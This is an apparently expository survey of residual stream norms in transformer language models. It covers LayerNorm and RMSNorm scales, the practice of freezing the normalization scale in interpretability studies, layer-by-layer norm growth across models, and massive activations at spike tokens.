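# How the residual stream norm varies across layers, tokens and prompts in transformers, and when the normalization scale can be treated as constant

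## The normalization scale and what it means to hold it constant

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a starting vector called its embedding, and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. A layer usually has two sublayers, an attention block and an MLP. The attention block moves information between token positions, and the MLP is a small feed-forward network that treats each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at each position into logits, which are scores for every possible next token.

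A sublayer does not overwrite the vector at a position. It adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. For one position, after $n$ sublayers, with $e$ for the embedding and $f_i$ for the output of sublayer $i$, it is a plain sum:

$$x = e + f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_n$$

Mechanistic interpretability, which studies what each part of a trained network does, relies heavily on this sum. The unembedding is a linear map, so if it acted on $x$ directly, the logit of any word would split into one contribution per sublayer.

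Most large language models use the pre-norm design, in which each sublayer computes on a copy of the residual stream divided by a measure of the copy's size, while the stream itself stays unnormalized. A final layer normalization comes just before the unembedding. Because the divisor depends on all the terms summed in the stream, no term has an effect independent of the others. Researchers often avoid this problem by replacing the divisor with a constant. This can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

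### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

For a vector $x$ with $d$ entries ($d$ is the width of the model), LayerNorm computes

$$\mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^2 + \epsilon}, \qquad \mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

LayerNorm centers the vector by subtracting its average entry $\mu$, divides by $\sigma$, multiplies each entry by a learned gain $\gamma$ and adds a learned bias $\beta$. The constant $\epsilon$, about $10^{-5}$ in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), prevents division by zero. The value of $\epsilon$ matters only when the vector's entries are all nearly equal, because centering then leaves them all close to zero.

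RMSNorm drops the centering and the bias and divides by the root mean square of the entries:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}}$$

Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use it, according to the same guide, and *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) lists Gemma-3 and OLMo-3 as well. The older GPT-2, which interpretability researchers still often study, uses LayerNorm.

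The normalization scale is the number these formulas divide by, which is the standard deviation of the vector's entries in LayerNorm and their root mean square in RMSNorm. The network computes it separately for every token at every normalization layer, using only that token's vector.

### Everything except the division folds into the weights

Most of LayerNorm is linear in disguise. The average entry is a linear function of $x$, so subtracting it amounts to multiplying by a fixed matrix, $C = I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, which erases the component of $x$ along the direction $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ and leaves the rest alone. The gain is a diagonal matrix $G$. Whatever comes after the normalization begins by multiplying with some weight matrix $W$ and perhaps adding a bias $b$, and so

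$$W\,\mathrm{LN}(x) + b = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,(W G C)\,x + (W\beta + b)$$

Both brackets are constants once training ends, so one can compute them in advance, store them as new weights, and delete the centering, gain and bias without changing any output. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) points to a standard software routine for this, `fold_ln`. With RMSNorm, only the gain needs folding.

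The factor $1/\sigma(x)$ remains, and it is the only nonlinear step in the normalization. As Elhage and colleagues explain, batch normalization uses stored estimates of the mean and variance after training, so the whole operation can be folded into the adjacent weights. LayerNorm has no stored estimates, so its scale still depends on the input.

If $x$ doubles, $\sigma$ doubles too and the normalized copy stays the same. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) states as a proposition that when a function's output stays the same as its input is rescaled, its derivative shrinks as the input gets longer. An addition of a given size therefore changes the next sublayer's input half as much when the stream is twice as long. The same paper warns against judging this sensitivity from one overall norm for the whole sequence. LayerNorm normalizes each token separately, so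 the token with the smallest spread of entries is the most sensitive, and an overall norm reflects that token's sensitivity only if all the tokens grow and shrink together.

### From scale to norm

Published measurements usually give the norm of the residual stream and not the scale. The norm, written $\|x\|$, is the ordinary length of the vector: the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *Sessa* (2026), a paper on an architecture that mixes attention with state-space models, writes the LayerNorm scale in a form that makes the link plain. Ignoring $\epsilon$,

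$$\sigma = \frac{\|x - \mu\mathbf{1}\|}{\sqrt{d}}$$

For a vector whose entries average to zero, the scale is the norm divided by $\sqrt{d}$. In a model of width $d = 1{,}600$, a centered vector of norm 400 has a scale of $400/40 = 10$. In a model of width 6,400, the same norm gives a scale of 5, so raw norms from models of different widths are not directly comparable.

If the entries do not average to zero, the two versions of the scale differ a little. The squared root mean square equals $\sigma^2 + \mu^2$, so the LayerNorm scale $\sigma$ is never larger than the root mean square. For example, if the vector of norm 400 has an average entry of 2, its root mean square is still 10, but its standard deviation is $\sqrt{100 - 4}$, about 9.8.

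From here on we use two standard deviations. The LayerNorm scale is the standard deviation of the $d$ entries of a single vector. The second is the standard deviation of these scales across many tokens, which measures how much they differ. Dividing it by the mean scale gives the coefficient of variation, which expresses the spread as a proportion. For a centered vector, the norm is $\sqrt{d}$ times the scale, so a published coefficient of variation for norms also applies to scales. For example, three tokens with norms 300, 400 and 500 have a mean norm of 400 and a standard deviation of about 82, so the coefficient of variation is about 0.2. At width 1,600 their scales are 7.5, 10 and 12.5, which have the same coefficient of variation.

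### Three meanings of "constant"

Write $\sigma(t, p)$ for the scale at token $t$ of prompt $p$, at some particular normalization layer.

The mildest substitution is the **frozen scale**. A researcher runs the model on a prompt, records $\sigma(t, p)$ at every token and every normalization layer, and reuses those values while splitting the stream into parts or changing one of them. If they remove an attention head's output $c$ from the stream, the calculation still divides by $\sigma(x)$, whereas the model would divide by $\sigma(x - c)$. This assumes that removing the component doesn't change the scale at that one token.

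A **single fixed scale** is a much more drastic change, because every token of every prompt shares one number $s$ at each normalization layer. Dividing by $s$ gives the correct normalized vector multiplied by $\sigma(t, p)/s$, so a token whose scale is 20% above $s$ produces an input 20% too large. If $s$ is the average scale, the standard deviation of these ratios is the coefficient of variation of the scale. Baroni and colleagues built GPT-2 models that run this way, but only by fine-tuning them while replacing the normalization blocks one at a time.

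The last assumption is **transfer between prompts**, meaning that a scale measured on some text also works for other text. It can fail even when a single scale works perfectly within each prompt. Suppose every token of a news article has scale 10 and every token of a computer program has scale 15. Using the article's scale for the program makes every normalized input 1.5 times too large. Conversely, the scale can vary widely between tokens within each prompt while the layer's average stays nearly the same across prompts. The average then transfers well but is accurate for few individual tokens.

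The normalization scale can be close to constant in one variable and not in another, and some approximations hold it constant in only one. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) approximates the normalization before attention, where the vector at position $i$ is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. For one part of the attention score, the paper replaces the norm of that vector with the norm the same token would have at the attending position. This is nearly perfect when the two positions are close, because the norm changes slowly with position. For another part, it keeps the position but replaces the norm of the token's embedding with a constant, the midpoint of the range over tokens. That approximation is much worse for nearby positions.

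*Sessa* constructs a case where a single scale works. To extend a proof to networks with LayerNorm, the paper adds coordinates with a fixed pattern to the vector, which makes LayerNorm approximately linear on the inputs the proof needs. A large fixed part has this effect because the varying part then barely changes the total norm. Suppose the fixed part has norm 400, and everything that varies is orthogonal to it with norm at most 40. The total norm then stays between 400 and about 402, so at width 1,600 the scale stays between 10 and 10.05. Measurements would be needed to tell whether trained models come anywhere near this.

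### Why spread across tokens and error from freezing are separate questions

A frozen scale is exact on the run that supplied it, because the researcher divides by the same $\sigma(x)$ that the model did. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) makes this point when it treats the standard deviation as a constant in a small transformer that plays legal moves in Othello. Once the scale is a known factor, the logits again split into a sum with one term per sublayer, which *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (Kamigaito, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) writes out for models with RMSNorm. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) does the same inside FLUX.1, an image-generating transformer. It recomputes the mean, which is linear, and holds only the denominator constant.

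Holding the normalization scale constant at each token doesn't require tokens to have similar norms. For example, if the first token of a prompt has norm 12,000 and all the others have norm 400, then at width 1,600 their scales are 300 and 10. Freezing the scale at 300 for the first token and 10 for the others gives exactly the right result, but no single scale would suit both kinds of token.

Suppose instead that every token has norm exactly 400, so that the coefficient of variation is zero and a single fixed scale is exact for the intact model. Removing a component of norm 240 that is orthogonal to the rest of one token's stream leaves a norm of 320 and a scale of 8. The real model would then divide by 8, while the frozen calculation still divides by 10, so the remaining components are 1.25 times as large after normalization in the real model as in the frozen calculation. Removing a component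 of norm 4 would leave the scale between 9.9 and 10.1, whatever the component's direction.

The error from freezing therefore depends on the size of the changed part and its direction relative to the rest of the stream at that token. It does not depend on how much the norm varies between tokens, so freezing the scale can't be justified by a small coefficient of variation or ruled out by a huge norm at the first token. The error can be large. In GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues found that estimates of attention heads' effects made with the final scale frozen were off by about half the true effect on average.

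### Who freezes the scale, and what for

Elhage and colleagues mostly left normalization out of their equations and dealt with it in an appendix. A scalar can move past linear operations, so they folded everything except the division into neighbouring weights and treated the scale as a variable reweighting of the paths through that layer. They noted that paths through different sets of layers have different scales, which makes the paths' weights hard to compare.

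Attribution graphs made freezing a routine part of larger studies. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) draw a network of the features active on one prompt, with edges for each feature's contributions to others. The features are interpretable units learned by a substitute they trained for the MLPs. They want the edges into a feature to add up to its input, before the threshold that decides whether it fires. That requires everything between features to be linear, so they freeze the attention patterns and the normalization denominators. After they correct for the substitute's errors, every activation and logit matches the original model on that prompt. They compare the result to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther away. When they perturbed the frozen version and the real model in the same way, the sizes of the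 effects differed greatly over several layers. They suspect this is because the frozen denominators do not respond to the perturbation, but they did not isolate the cause.

The scale can also be frozen only when computing gradients. An ordinary gradient accounts for how a larger output from one component raises $\sigma$ and so shrinks all the others. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that this makes components look less important than they are, and treats $\sigma$ as constant in the backward pass.

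*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) freezes the scale as an experimental control. The paper looks for backup heads in GPT-2 Small, attention heads that take over when researchers knock out the ones that normally do a job. A knockout changes the scale downstream, which alone could make other heads appear more active. The experiment therefore repeats the damaged run with the denominators from the intact one, a deliberate departure from what the model would do. With the scale frozen, the method's score for separating known backups from other heads (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) rose from 0.941 to 0.983, so rescaling had not created the signal. Freezing the centering mean as well gave 0.978.

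*Logit-Contribution Scoring* leaves the final normalization out of its scores because, the paper argues, in RMSNorm models the normalization acts at each step almost like one common rescaling. A common factor would not change the order of the heads at that step. The paper calls the omission an approximation.

Freezing the scale can split a logit into contributions that add up to it exactly, but those contributions don't necessarily show what the logit responds to. *READ* (2026), which traces a video classifier's decisions back to parts of its input, makes this distinction. The logit depends on the direction of the stream and not on its length, so its true gradient has no component along the stream. The frozen direction does have one, and in that classifier it made up 32–44% of that direction. An input token that only lengthens the stream doesn't change the logit, but the frozen calculation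 still assigns it a contribution.

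## Measurements of norm growth from layer to layer

In most models that researchers have measured, the residual stream norm is several times larger near the output than near the input. This growth alone is not evidence against a frozen scale or a single fixed scale, since both use a separate number for each normalization layer. But the number for one layer can't be reused at another, and the effect of an output of a given size depends on the layer's depth.

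A layer's growth factor at a given token is the norm of the residual stream after the layer divided by the norm before it. A growth factor of 1.045 means the norm grew by 4.5%.

### GPT-2 XL and other older models

Stefan Heimersheim and Alex Turner made the first systematic measurement in 2023, mostly on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and a width of 1,600. They had GPT-4 write dozens of strings that could plausibly have come from GPT-2's training data, added a few of their own, and recorded the norm at every layer and token position except position 0. Their software puts an end-of-text token there, and its norm follows a very different curve, which the next section covers.

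The same software rewrites the weights so that the entries of every residual stream vector average to zero, without changing the model's outputs. The norms that Heimersheim and Turner plot are therefore 40 times the LayerNorm scale.

Between layers 5 and 41, the norm grew by about 4.5% per layer. On a logarithmic axis, the curves of individual tokens are close to straight lines, so the growth factor is roughly constant across these layers, but it is much higher in the first few layers. Over 36 layers, growth of 4.5% per layer multiplies the norm by $1.045^{36} \approx 4.9$, so a token with a scale of 2 at layer 5 would have a scale of almost 10 at layer 41.

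Heimersheim and Turner plotted the same curves for other open models, including the OPT, GPT-Neo and Pythia families, and most showed long stretches of steady exponential growth. But in the smallest models, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2 small, the growth factor rises with depth, so the norm grows faster than exponentially. In some models from EleutherAI, which made GPT-Neo and Pythia, the norm falls in the later layers. This fall surprised Heimersheim and Turner, who had expected that sublayers would have trouble cancelling what was already in the stream because they receive only a normalized copy of it.

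### Measurements from 2026

Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, measured norm growth in three models on 128-token sequences from the WikiText corpus. Over the layers they analysed, the norm grew 4.3-fold in GPT-2 small, 1.5-fold in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4-fold in Qwen3-8B-Base. They give growth factors per layer of 1.111, 1.077 and 1.326, respectively.

The per-layer growth factors do not match the total growth if they are applied at every layer. In GPT-2 small, a factor of 1.111 at all 12 layers would give a 3.5-fold increase, less than the measured 4.3-fold. The mismatch is much larger in Qwen3-8B-Base, where a factor of 1.326 would produce the whole 4.4-fold increase in a little over five layers and an increase of about 160-fold over 18 layers, half the model. The per-layer factors may describe only a few layers, perhaps those where the norm was growing quickly, so it would be a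 mistake to extrapolate them to the whole model.

Dhor and Chen checked their method against the measured norm growth. It treats depth like time and fits a linear rule that predicts features of the residual stream after a layer from features of the stream before it. Each eigenvalue of the rule is the factor by which one pattern in the features grows or shrinks per layer. When the features included the logarithm of the norm, the largest eigenvalues for three models were 1.137, 1.107 and 1.291, each within 3% of the growth factor measured for that model.

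That agreement is only rough, since the fitted pattern grows by 13.7% per layer in GPT-2 small, against a measured 11.1%, and by 10.7% in Gemma-2-2B, against 7.7%. It is also unclear why adding the logarithm should produce this eigenvalue. If the norm grows by a constant factor, its logarithm grows by a constant amount, and a rule that only adds a constant has an eigenvalue of 1.

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, studied how three models represent numbers while doing arithmetic. Their prompts ask for only a number and end in a problem such as 23+17=. They read the residual stream at the final equals sign, after each of five layers. From the first of these layers to the last, the mean norm grew 3.1-fold over 20 layers in GPT-J 6B, 8.8-fold over 24 layers in Llama 3.1 8B and 3.7-fold over 24 layers in Pythia 6.9B.

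| Model | Layers compared | Total growth | Growth factor per layer | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 5 to 41 of 48 | 4.9 | 1.045 | Heimersheim and Turner |
| GPT-J 6B | 4 to 24 of 28 | 3.1 | 1.058 (if even) | Kumar and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 to 28 of 32 | 8.8 | 1.095 (if even) | Kumar and colleagues |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4 to 28 of 32 | 3.7 | 1.056 (if even) | Kumar and colleagues |
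| GPT-2 small | analysed range, of 12 | 4.3 | 1.111 | Dhor and Chen |
| Gemma-2-2B | analysed range, of 26 | 1.5 | 1.077 | Dhor and Chen |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | analysed range, of 36 | 4.4 | 1.326 | Dhor and Chen |

The entries marked "if even" are the growth factors that would produce the measured totals if the norm grew by the same factor at every layer. They are close to the figure for GPT-2 XL, except in Llama, where the norm grows about twice as fast.

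GPT-J, Llama and Pythia all have a width of 4,096, so their norms are directly comparable. At each sampled depth, the norms in GPT-J and Pythia were between 4.8 and 20.1 times as large as in Llama. Llama's norm starts much smaller and grows faster, so the ratio of GPT-J's norm to Llama's falls by a factor of about 2.8 over the sampled layers. The norms therefore differ far more between these models than their growth factors do.

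These numbers come from one prompt template and one token position. The last sampled layer in Pythia 6.9B is layer 28 of 32, so the measurement would miss a decline in the final four layers like the one Heimersheim and Turner saw in some EleutherAI models.

Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, write that the norm often grows by several orders of magnitude between the embeddings and the final layers. Every total in the table is below ten, but these ranges leave out the first layers, where the norm in GPT-2 XL grew fastest, and the last ones. Outliers may account for part of the difference. Srivastava and Kanan's examples include massive activations, which are single entries more than 3,000 times the mean and occur at very few tokens.

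Their own measurements, on 16 open models from nine families, are of the learned gain $\gamma$ inside the normalization. In LLaMA-2 7B, the average gain before the MLP rises almost steadily with depth. The gain acts after the division, so one cannot infer the scale from it.

In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) projected the last-token residual stream of three instruction-tuned Llama models onto the few directions in which it varied most across prompts and layers. In this projection, the points move outward with depth and each layer's cluster is larger than the last. A growing norm would produce this pattern, but a few directions are not enough to tell how large the norm is.

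### What distorts a norm curve

The first token can badly distort the average norm. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) reports that the norm at position 0 peaks at 310× in layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B and at 11× in layer 7 of Gemma-3-12B. Suppose the first token of a 128-token prompt has norm 310 and the others have norm 1. The mean norm is then about 3.4. If the other tokens' norms triple over the following layers while the first token's norm stays at 310, the mean rises only to 5.4, a 1.6-fold increase. The distortion would be worse in a shorter prompt. Padding tokens cause a similar problem, since Heimersheim and Turner found that their norms also follow irregular curves.

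The same spikes can affect measurements of things other than norms. Gahtan and colleagues study how similar the stream is at different layers, and summarize this in one number, which they call effective depth. They first average the stream over all tokens in each passage, so a token with a huge norm dominates the average. They then compare each model with an idealized one whose layers all add unrelated outputs. Fifteen of their sixteen models had a lower effective depth than this reference, meaning their layers were more alike. Gemma-3-12B was about 18% above the reference, but rescaling every token's vector to the same length before averaging brought it below too.

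The measured growth also depends on the kind of average used. Suppose one token's norm goes from 100 to 200 across a layer, while another's stays at 400. The mean norm rises from 250 to 300, a factor of 1.2, but the average of the two growth factors is 1.5. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the norms, grows by a factor of about 1.4. The mean of the scales is the relevant average for choosing a single fixed scale. The geometric mean better describes how a typical token grows because a few long vectors influence it less. In the 128-token example, the first token raises the mean norm 3.4-fold but the geometric mean by only about 5%.

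Variance can also cause confusion because it is the square of the scale. Growth of 4.5% per layer in the norm is 9.2% in the variance, and a 4.9-fold increase in the norm is a 24-fold increase in the variance. Srivastava and Kanan report that their modified normalization gives the stream 4 to 100 times the variance it has in the model they started from, which is 2 to 10 times the norm.

Finally, where in the layer one reads the stream matters. In a model that runs its two sublayers in sequence, one can read it before attention, between attention and the MLP, or after the MLP. Heimersheim and Turner measured GPT-2 XL at the last two points and found the same exponential trend at both. The MLP outputs are larger than the attention outputs and keep pace with the stream's growth, while the attention outputs fall behind it from about layer 30. GPT-J and Pythia run attention and the MLP in parallel,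 so they have no middle point.

A related mistake is to be off by one layer, for example by using the norm after layer 5 as the norm before it. The error is 4.5% if the norm grows by a factor of 1.045 per layer, and about a third at the factor of 1.326 that Dhor and Chen give for Qwen3-8B-Base.

### When "exponential" is a fair description

Exponential growth means that the norm grows by the same factor at every layer. If every layer instead adds an output of the same length in the same direction, the norm grows linearly with the number of layers. Srivastava and Kanan cite 2026 work on residual connections that derives this linear growth. If the outputs have the same length but are at right angles to each other, the norm grows with the square root of the number of layers. Gahtan and colleagues use a reference model of this kind.

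The three laws differ clearly in their growth factor from one layer to the next. If the embedding is ignored, linear growth gives a factor of 1.2 from layer 5 to layer 6 but only 1.025 from layer 40 to layer 41. Under square-root growth, the factor falls from about 1.095 to 1.012 between the same layers. In GPT-2 XL, it stays near 1.045 throughout this range, so growth is roughly exponential across those 36 layers, three quarters of the model.

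The total growth between two layers is much weaker evidence, since any of the three laws can produce it. The norms at the middle layers distinguish the laws only if the total growth is large. If the norm grows 4.9-fold, linear growth makes it about 33% higher at the halfway point than exponential growth does. For the 1.5-fold growth in Gemma-2-2B, the difference is 2%, which ordinary variation between tokens could easily hide. The norms in GPT-J, Llama and Pythia grow enough for this test, but it requires measurements at the layers in between.

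The description fails for GPT-2 small and DistilGPT2, where the growth speeds up, and for the EleutherAI models whose norm eventually falls. When growth is uneven, the choice of layers can also greatly affect the measured total, as in GPT-2 small. In an earlier plot by Heimersheim, the average scale rises about eightfold, from about 2 after the first layer to nearly 16 after the last, while Dhor and Chen found 4.3-fold growth over the range they analysed. Differences in texts and averaging may also have contributed to the gap.

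There is also some reason to doubt that the norm grows at a steady exponential rate in newer models. Gahtan and colleagues cite measurements by Csordás and colleagues (2025) in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, where layers in the second half of the model contributed far less to the stream than layers in the first half. If the contributions shrink relative to the stream, the growth factor should fall with depth, unless the later outputs point more nearly in the same direction as the stream.

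### Early outputs become a smaller share of the stream

Suppose the MLP in the first layer writes an output of norm 5 into a stream of norm 100. If the stream's norm then grows by 5% per layer for 30 layers, it reaches about 432. The early output is still there, but its norm is now about 1.2% of the stream's, down from 5%. A sublayer at that depth reads a normalized copy of the stream, in which the early output is less than a quarter of its former size.

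The learned gains probably do little to change this. Srivastava and Kanan found that about 99% of the entries of the gain vector in LLaMA-2 7B increase with depth in the same way. Scaling nearly every entry by the same factor enlarges old and new outputs alike, so their shares stay the same. The remaining 1% of entries could still amplify particular directions more than others.

For the same reason, comparing interventions at different layers by their raw norms is misleading. In GPT-2 XL, a vector whose norm is 10% of the stream's at layer 5 would be only about 2% of it at layer 41. If adding this vector had a weaker effect at layer 41, that would not show that the later layer is less sensitive to its direction. Dividing the intervention's norm by the stream's norm at the same layer makes the comparison fairer.

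The shrinking share also reduces the error from freezing the scale. Removing the early output of norm 5 from the stream changes the scale by at most 5% when the stream's norm is 100, and by at most 1.2% when it is 432. If the output is at right angles to the rest of the stream, the change at norm 432 is less than 0.01%. These figures don't include the changes that the removal would cause in the outputs of the layers in between.

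*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) treats the imbalance as a design problem, since every layer takes about the same amount of compute but layers do not have the same opportunity to influence the stream. The proposed design multiplies each layer's output by the current norm of the stream, so a late layer does not need larger outputs to have the same influence. With this scaling alone, the gains of successive layers would multiply and the norm would grow exponentially. The design therefore also removes the part of each output that is parallel to the stream, which mostly makes the stream longer without changing its direction.

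Turner suggested testing how far back later layers need to read by giving each layer only the sum of what the most recent $k$ layers wrote. He called the smallest $k$ that leaves the model's behaviour essentially unchanged the effective layer horizon. Joseph Miller ran the experiment. GPT-2 small seemed too small to show such a horizon. In GPT-2 XL, the next-token prediction loss was almost 9 at the smallest $k$ and fell smoothly towards its normal value of 3.14 as $k$ grew, most steeply between 10 and 25 layers.

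Norm growth alone gives no reason to expect a very short horizon in GPT-2 XL. At 4.5% growth per layer, the stream had about 64% of its current norm 10 layers earlier and about 33% 25 layers earlier. With a horizon of 10, a layer therefore loses a vector almost two thirds as long as the stream it normally reads. The normalization then rescales what remains, so the experiment changes the scale as well as the content.

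Turner had predicted a roughly exponential decay in the importance of earlier layers, and Miller saw that pattern in his results. But Turner also pointed out a confounder. A horizon of 30 restricts only the layers with more than 30 layers before them, which is fewer than half of the 48, so part of the improvement at long horizons comes from leaving more of the model untouched. He proposed testing horizons of up to 20 layers and enforcing them only from layer 20 onwards, so that every horizon would restrict the same layers, though the test would not cover the first 20.

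## First tokens and other extreme outliers

The growth curves in the previous section leave out the first token of the prompt because its norm changes differently across layers. In many models it jumps within a few layers to between ten and several hundred times the norm of other tokens, stays near that level through the middle layers, and drops towards the end. A handful of entries in the vector usually account for almost the whole jump. Their values depend very little on the text, so the normalization scale at the first token is extreme but easy to predict.

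### The first token in GPT-2

Baroni and colleagues measured the first token's norm in GPT-2 Medium on 1,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens. The norm grew most in layer 3, from about 500 to 3,600. The model's width is 1,024, so the normalization scale grew from about 16 to 113. The first token's norm was typically close to ten times that of other tokens. In a version they fine-tuned to run without normalization, the first token's norm stayed between about 300 and 500 at every layer.

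*Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (Heimersheim and Turner, 2023) plots the norm of the end-of-text token at position 0 in GPT-2 XL. In the first layers, this norm grows by a very large factor, much more steeply than the norms of other tokens. It then levels off and falls after layer 35 of 48. Padding tokens have curves of the same shape.

The fall needs an explanation because a sublayer's normalized input does not include the length of what the sublayer would have to cancel. Heimersheim and Turner expect this problem to disappear at position 0. Tokens in these models cannot attend to later tokens, so the first token attends only to itself. If the first token is always the same, its vector at each layer is also the same on every prompt, and fixed weights can produce an output of the correct length. Heimersheim and Turner did not test this explanation.

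### Massive activations

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) traced norms like these to a few very large entries. They loosely define a massive activation as an entry of the residual stream whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median magnitude over all tokens and entries at that layer. In their LLaMA2-7B examples, a short sentence has about 40,000 entries at each layer, and at most four are massive activations. In one case these four had magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, and the median was 0.2. In LLaMA2-70B, the largest magnitudes exceed 15,000.

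When the residual stream was recorded after every layer on 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens, each model's massive activations always occupied the same few dimensions, whatever the text. These were dimensions 1415 and 2533 in LLaMA2-7B, 2100 and 4743 in LLaMA2-13B, and 2070 and 3398 in Mixtral-8x7B. In LLaMA2-7B, the massive activations first appeared in layer 2 and kept nearly the same values until layer 30 of 32.

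The token positions that carry massive activations, which later work calls spike tokens, differ between models. Sun, Chen and colleagues sorted the models into three classes:

| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| First token only | LLaMA2-13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| First token and the first period or newline | LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-7B-Chat |
| First token, delimiters such as periods and commas, and some words with little meaning, such as "and" or "of" | LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

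The entry for GPT-2 may be incomplete. Baroni and colleagues observed that in GPT-2 models, the residual stream vectors of end-of-text tokens have an unusually large spread of components wherever the tokens occur in a sequence. They excluded these tokens and position 0 when they computed a typical scale.

Massive activations are different from outlier features, which earlier work identified as dimensions with large values at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of these dimensions had massive activations. Massive activations affect the scale at very few tokens, far fewer than outlier features do.

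Over the 100 sequences, the two largest activations in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,556.8 and −1,507.0, with standard deviations of 141 and 83. If both are on the same token, they alone give it a norm of

$$\sqrt{2556.8^2 + 1507.0^2} \approx 2{,}970$$

The two largest entries have a combined norm of about 2,970 and the model's width is 4,096, so the scale at that token is at least $2{,}970/64 \approx 46$. Even if the other 4,094 entries had a combined norm of 100, they would raise the total norm by less than 0.1%.

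The scale of ordinary tokens in the same model is harder to work out from these figures. If their entries were normally distributed, a median magnitude of 0.2 would mean a scale of about 0.3. Real entries include more large values than a normal distribution would have, so the scale is probably higher. But unless it exceeds 4.6, the spike token's scale is at least ten times as large.

### Setting massive activations to zero or to their means

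Sun, Chen and colleagues then changed the massive activations only at the layer where they first appear, which is layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B and layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B. They measured the effect on perplexity (the exponential of the average next-token loss, where lower is better) and on average accuracy across five question-answering benchmarks.

Setting the activations to zero severely damaged both models. In LLaMA2-7B, perplexity on WikiText went from 5.47 to infinity, and accuracy fell from 69% to 37%. In LLaMA2-13B, perplexity went from 4.88 to 5,729. As a control, setting an equal number of activations of about median size to zero made no difference.

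Setting the activations to their average values left perplexity on WikiText at 5.47 and 4.88 and changed accuracy by no more than 0.02 percentage points. Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that massive activations work like bias terms, constants that the model needs but that carry no information about the input.

The set-to-zero test is harder to interpret, because zeroing the two entries also changes the scale. If the rest of the spike token's vector has a scale of about 0.4, zeroing them reduces the token's scale from 46 to 0.4, which makes the other entries over 100 times as large after normalization. The collapse could come from the loss of the two values, the growth of the other entries, or both.

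The set-to-mean test, by contrast, is close to a direct test of a constant scale. The two entries determine nearly the whole norm, so fixing them nearly fixes the scale at that token, and later layers change it only slightly until the spike disappears. The unchanged perplexity suggests that these models perform just as well when the scale at spike tokens is the same for every prompt. The scale at every other token could still vary during the test, so the result doesn't support using one scale for the whole prompt.

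### How a spike appears and disappears

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain how these values arise. They tracked the three largest entries of the residual stream through Llama and Qwen models and found the same rise, plateau and fall as in GPT-2 XL.

Spike tokens have ordinary magnitudes until one or two early sublayers raise them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues count attention blocks and MLPs separately, so Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks. The spike appears at block 4 (the MLP of layer 2) in Llama 2 7B and at block 8 (the MLP of layer 4) in Llama 2 13B. Sun, Chen and colleagues had found the same layers two years earlier.

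The plateau occurs because sublayers only add to the residual stream, so a large value stays there until a later sublayer cancels it. The intermediate blocks typically write values to the spike dimensions that are two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the spike.

The fall comes from one or a few late blocks that write values of about the same size with the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, this is block 62, the MLP of layer 31. Qwen2.5 14B has four of them, blocks 90, 92, 94 and 95 of 96. After these blocks, the spike token's entries return to the normal range.

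The early and late MLPs can write such large values because of how they respond to one particular direction. The MLPs in these models compute

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,h)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,h\big)$$

where $h$ is the normalized input and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU is a smooth function that is close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive and close to zero when $z$ is large and negative. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that SiLU leaves the vector almost unchanged at spike tokens. Each output entry is then a sum of products of two linear functions of $h$, which is a quadratic form $h^\top S_k h$ with a symmetric matrix $S_k$ for output entry $k$.

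For most output entries, the eigenvalues of $S_k$ are all of modest size. For the spike dimensions, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is far larger than the others, and its eigenvector $s$ is nearly the same for all the spike dimensions. Normalization gives $h$ a length of $\sqrt{d}$, if the learned gain is folded into the weights, so

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\,\cos^2\theta$$

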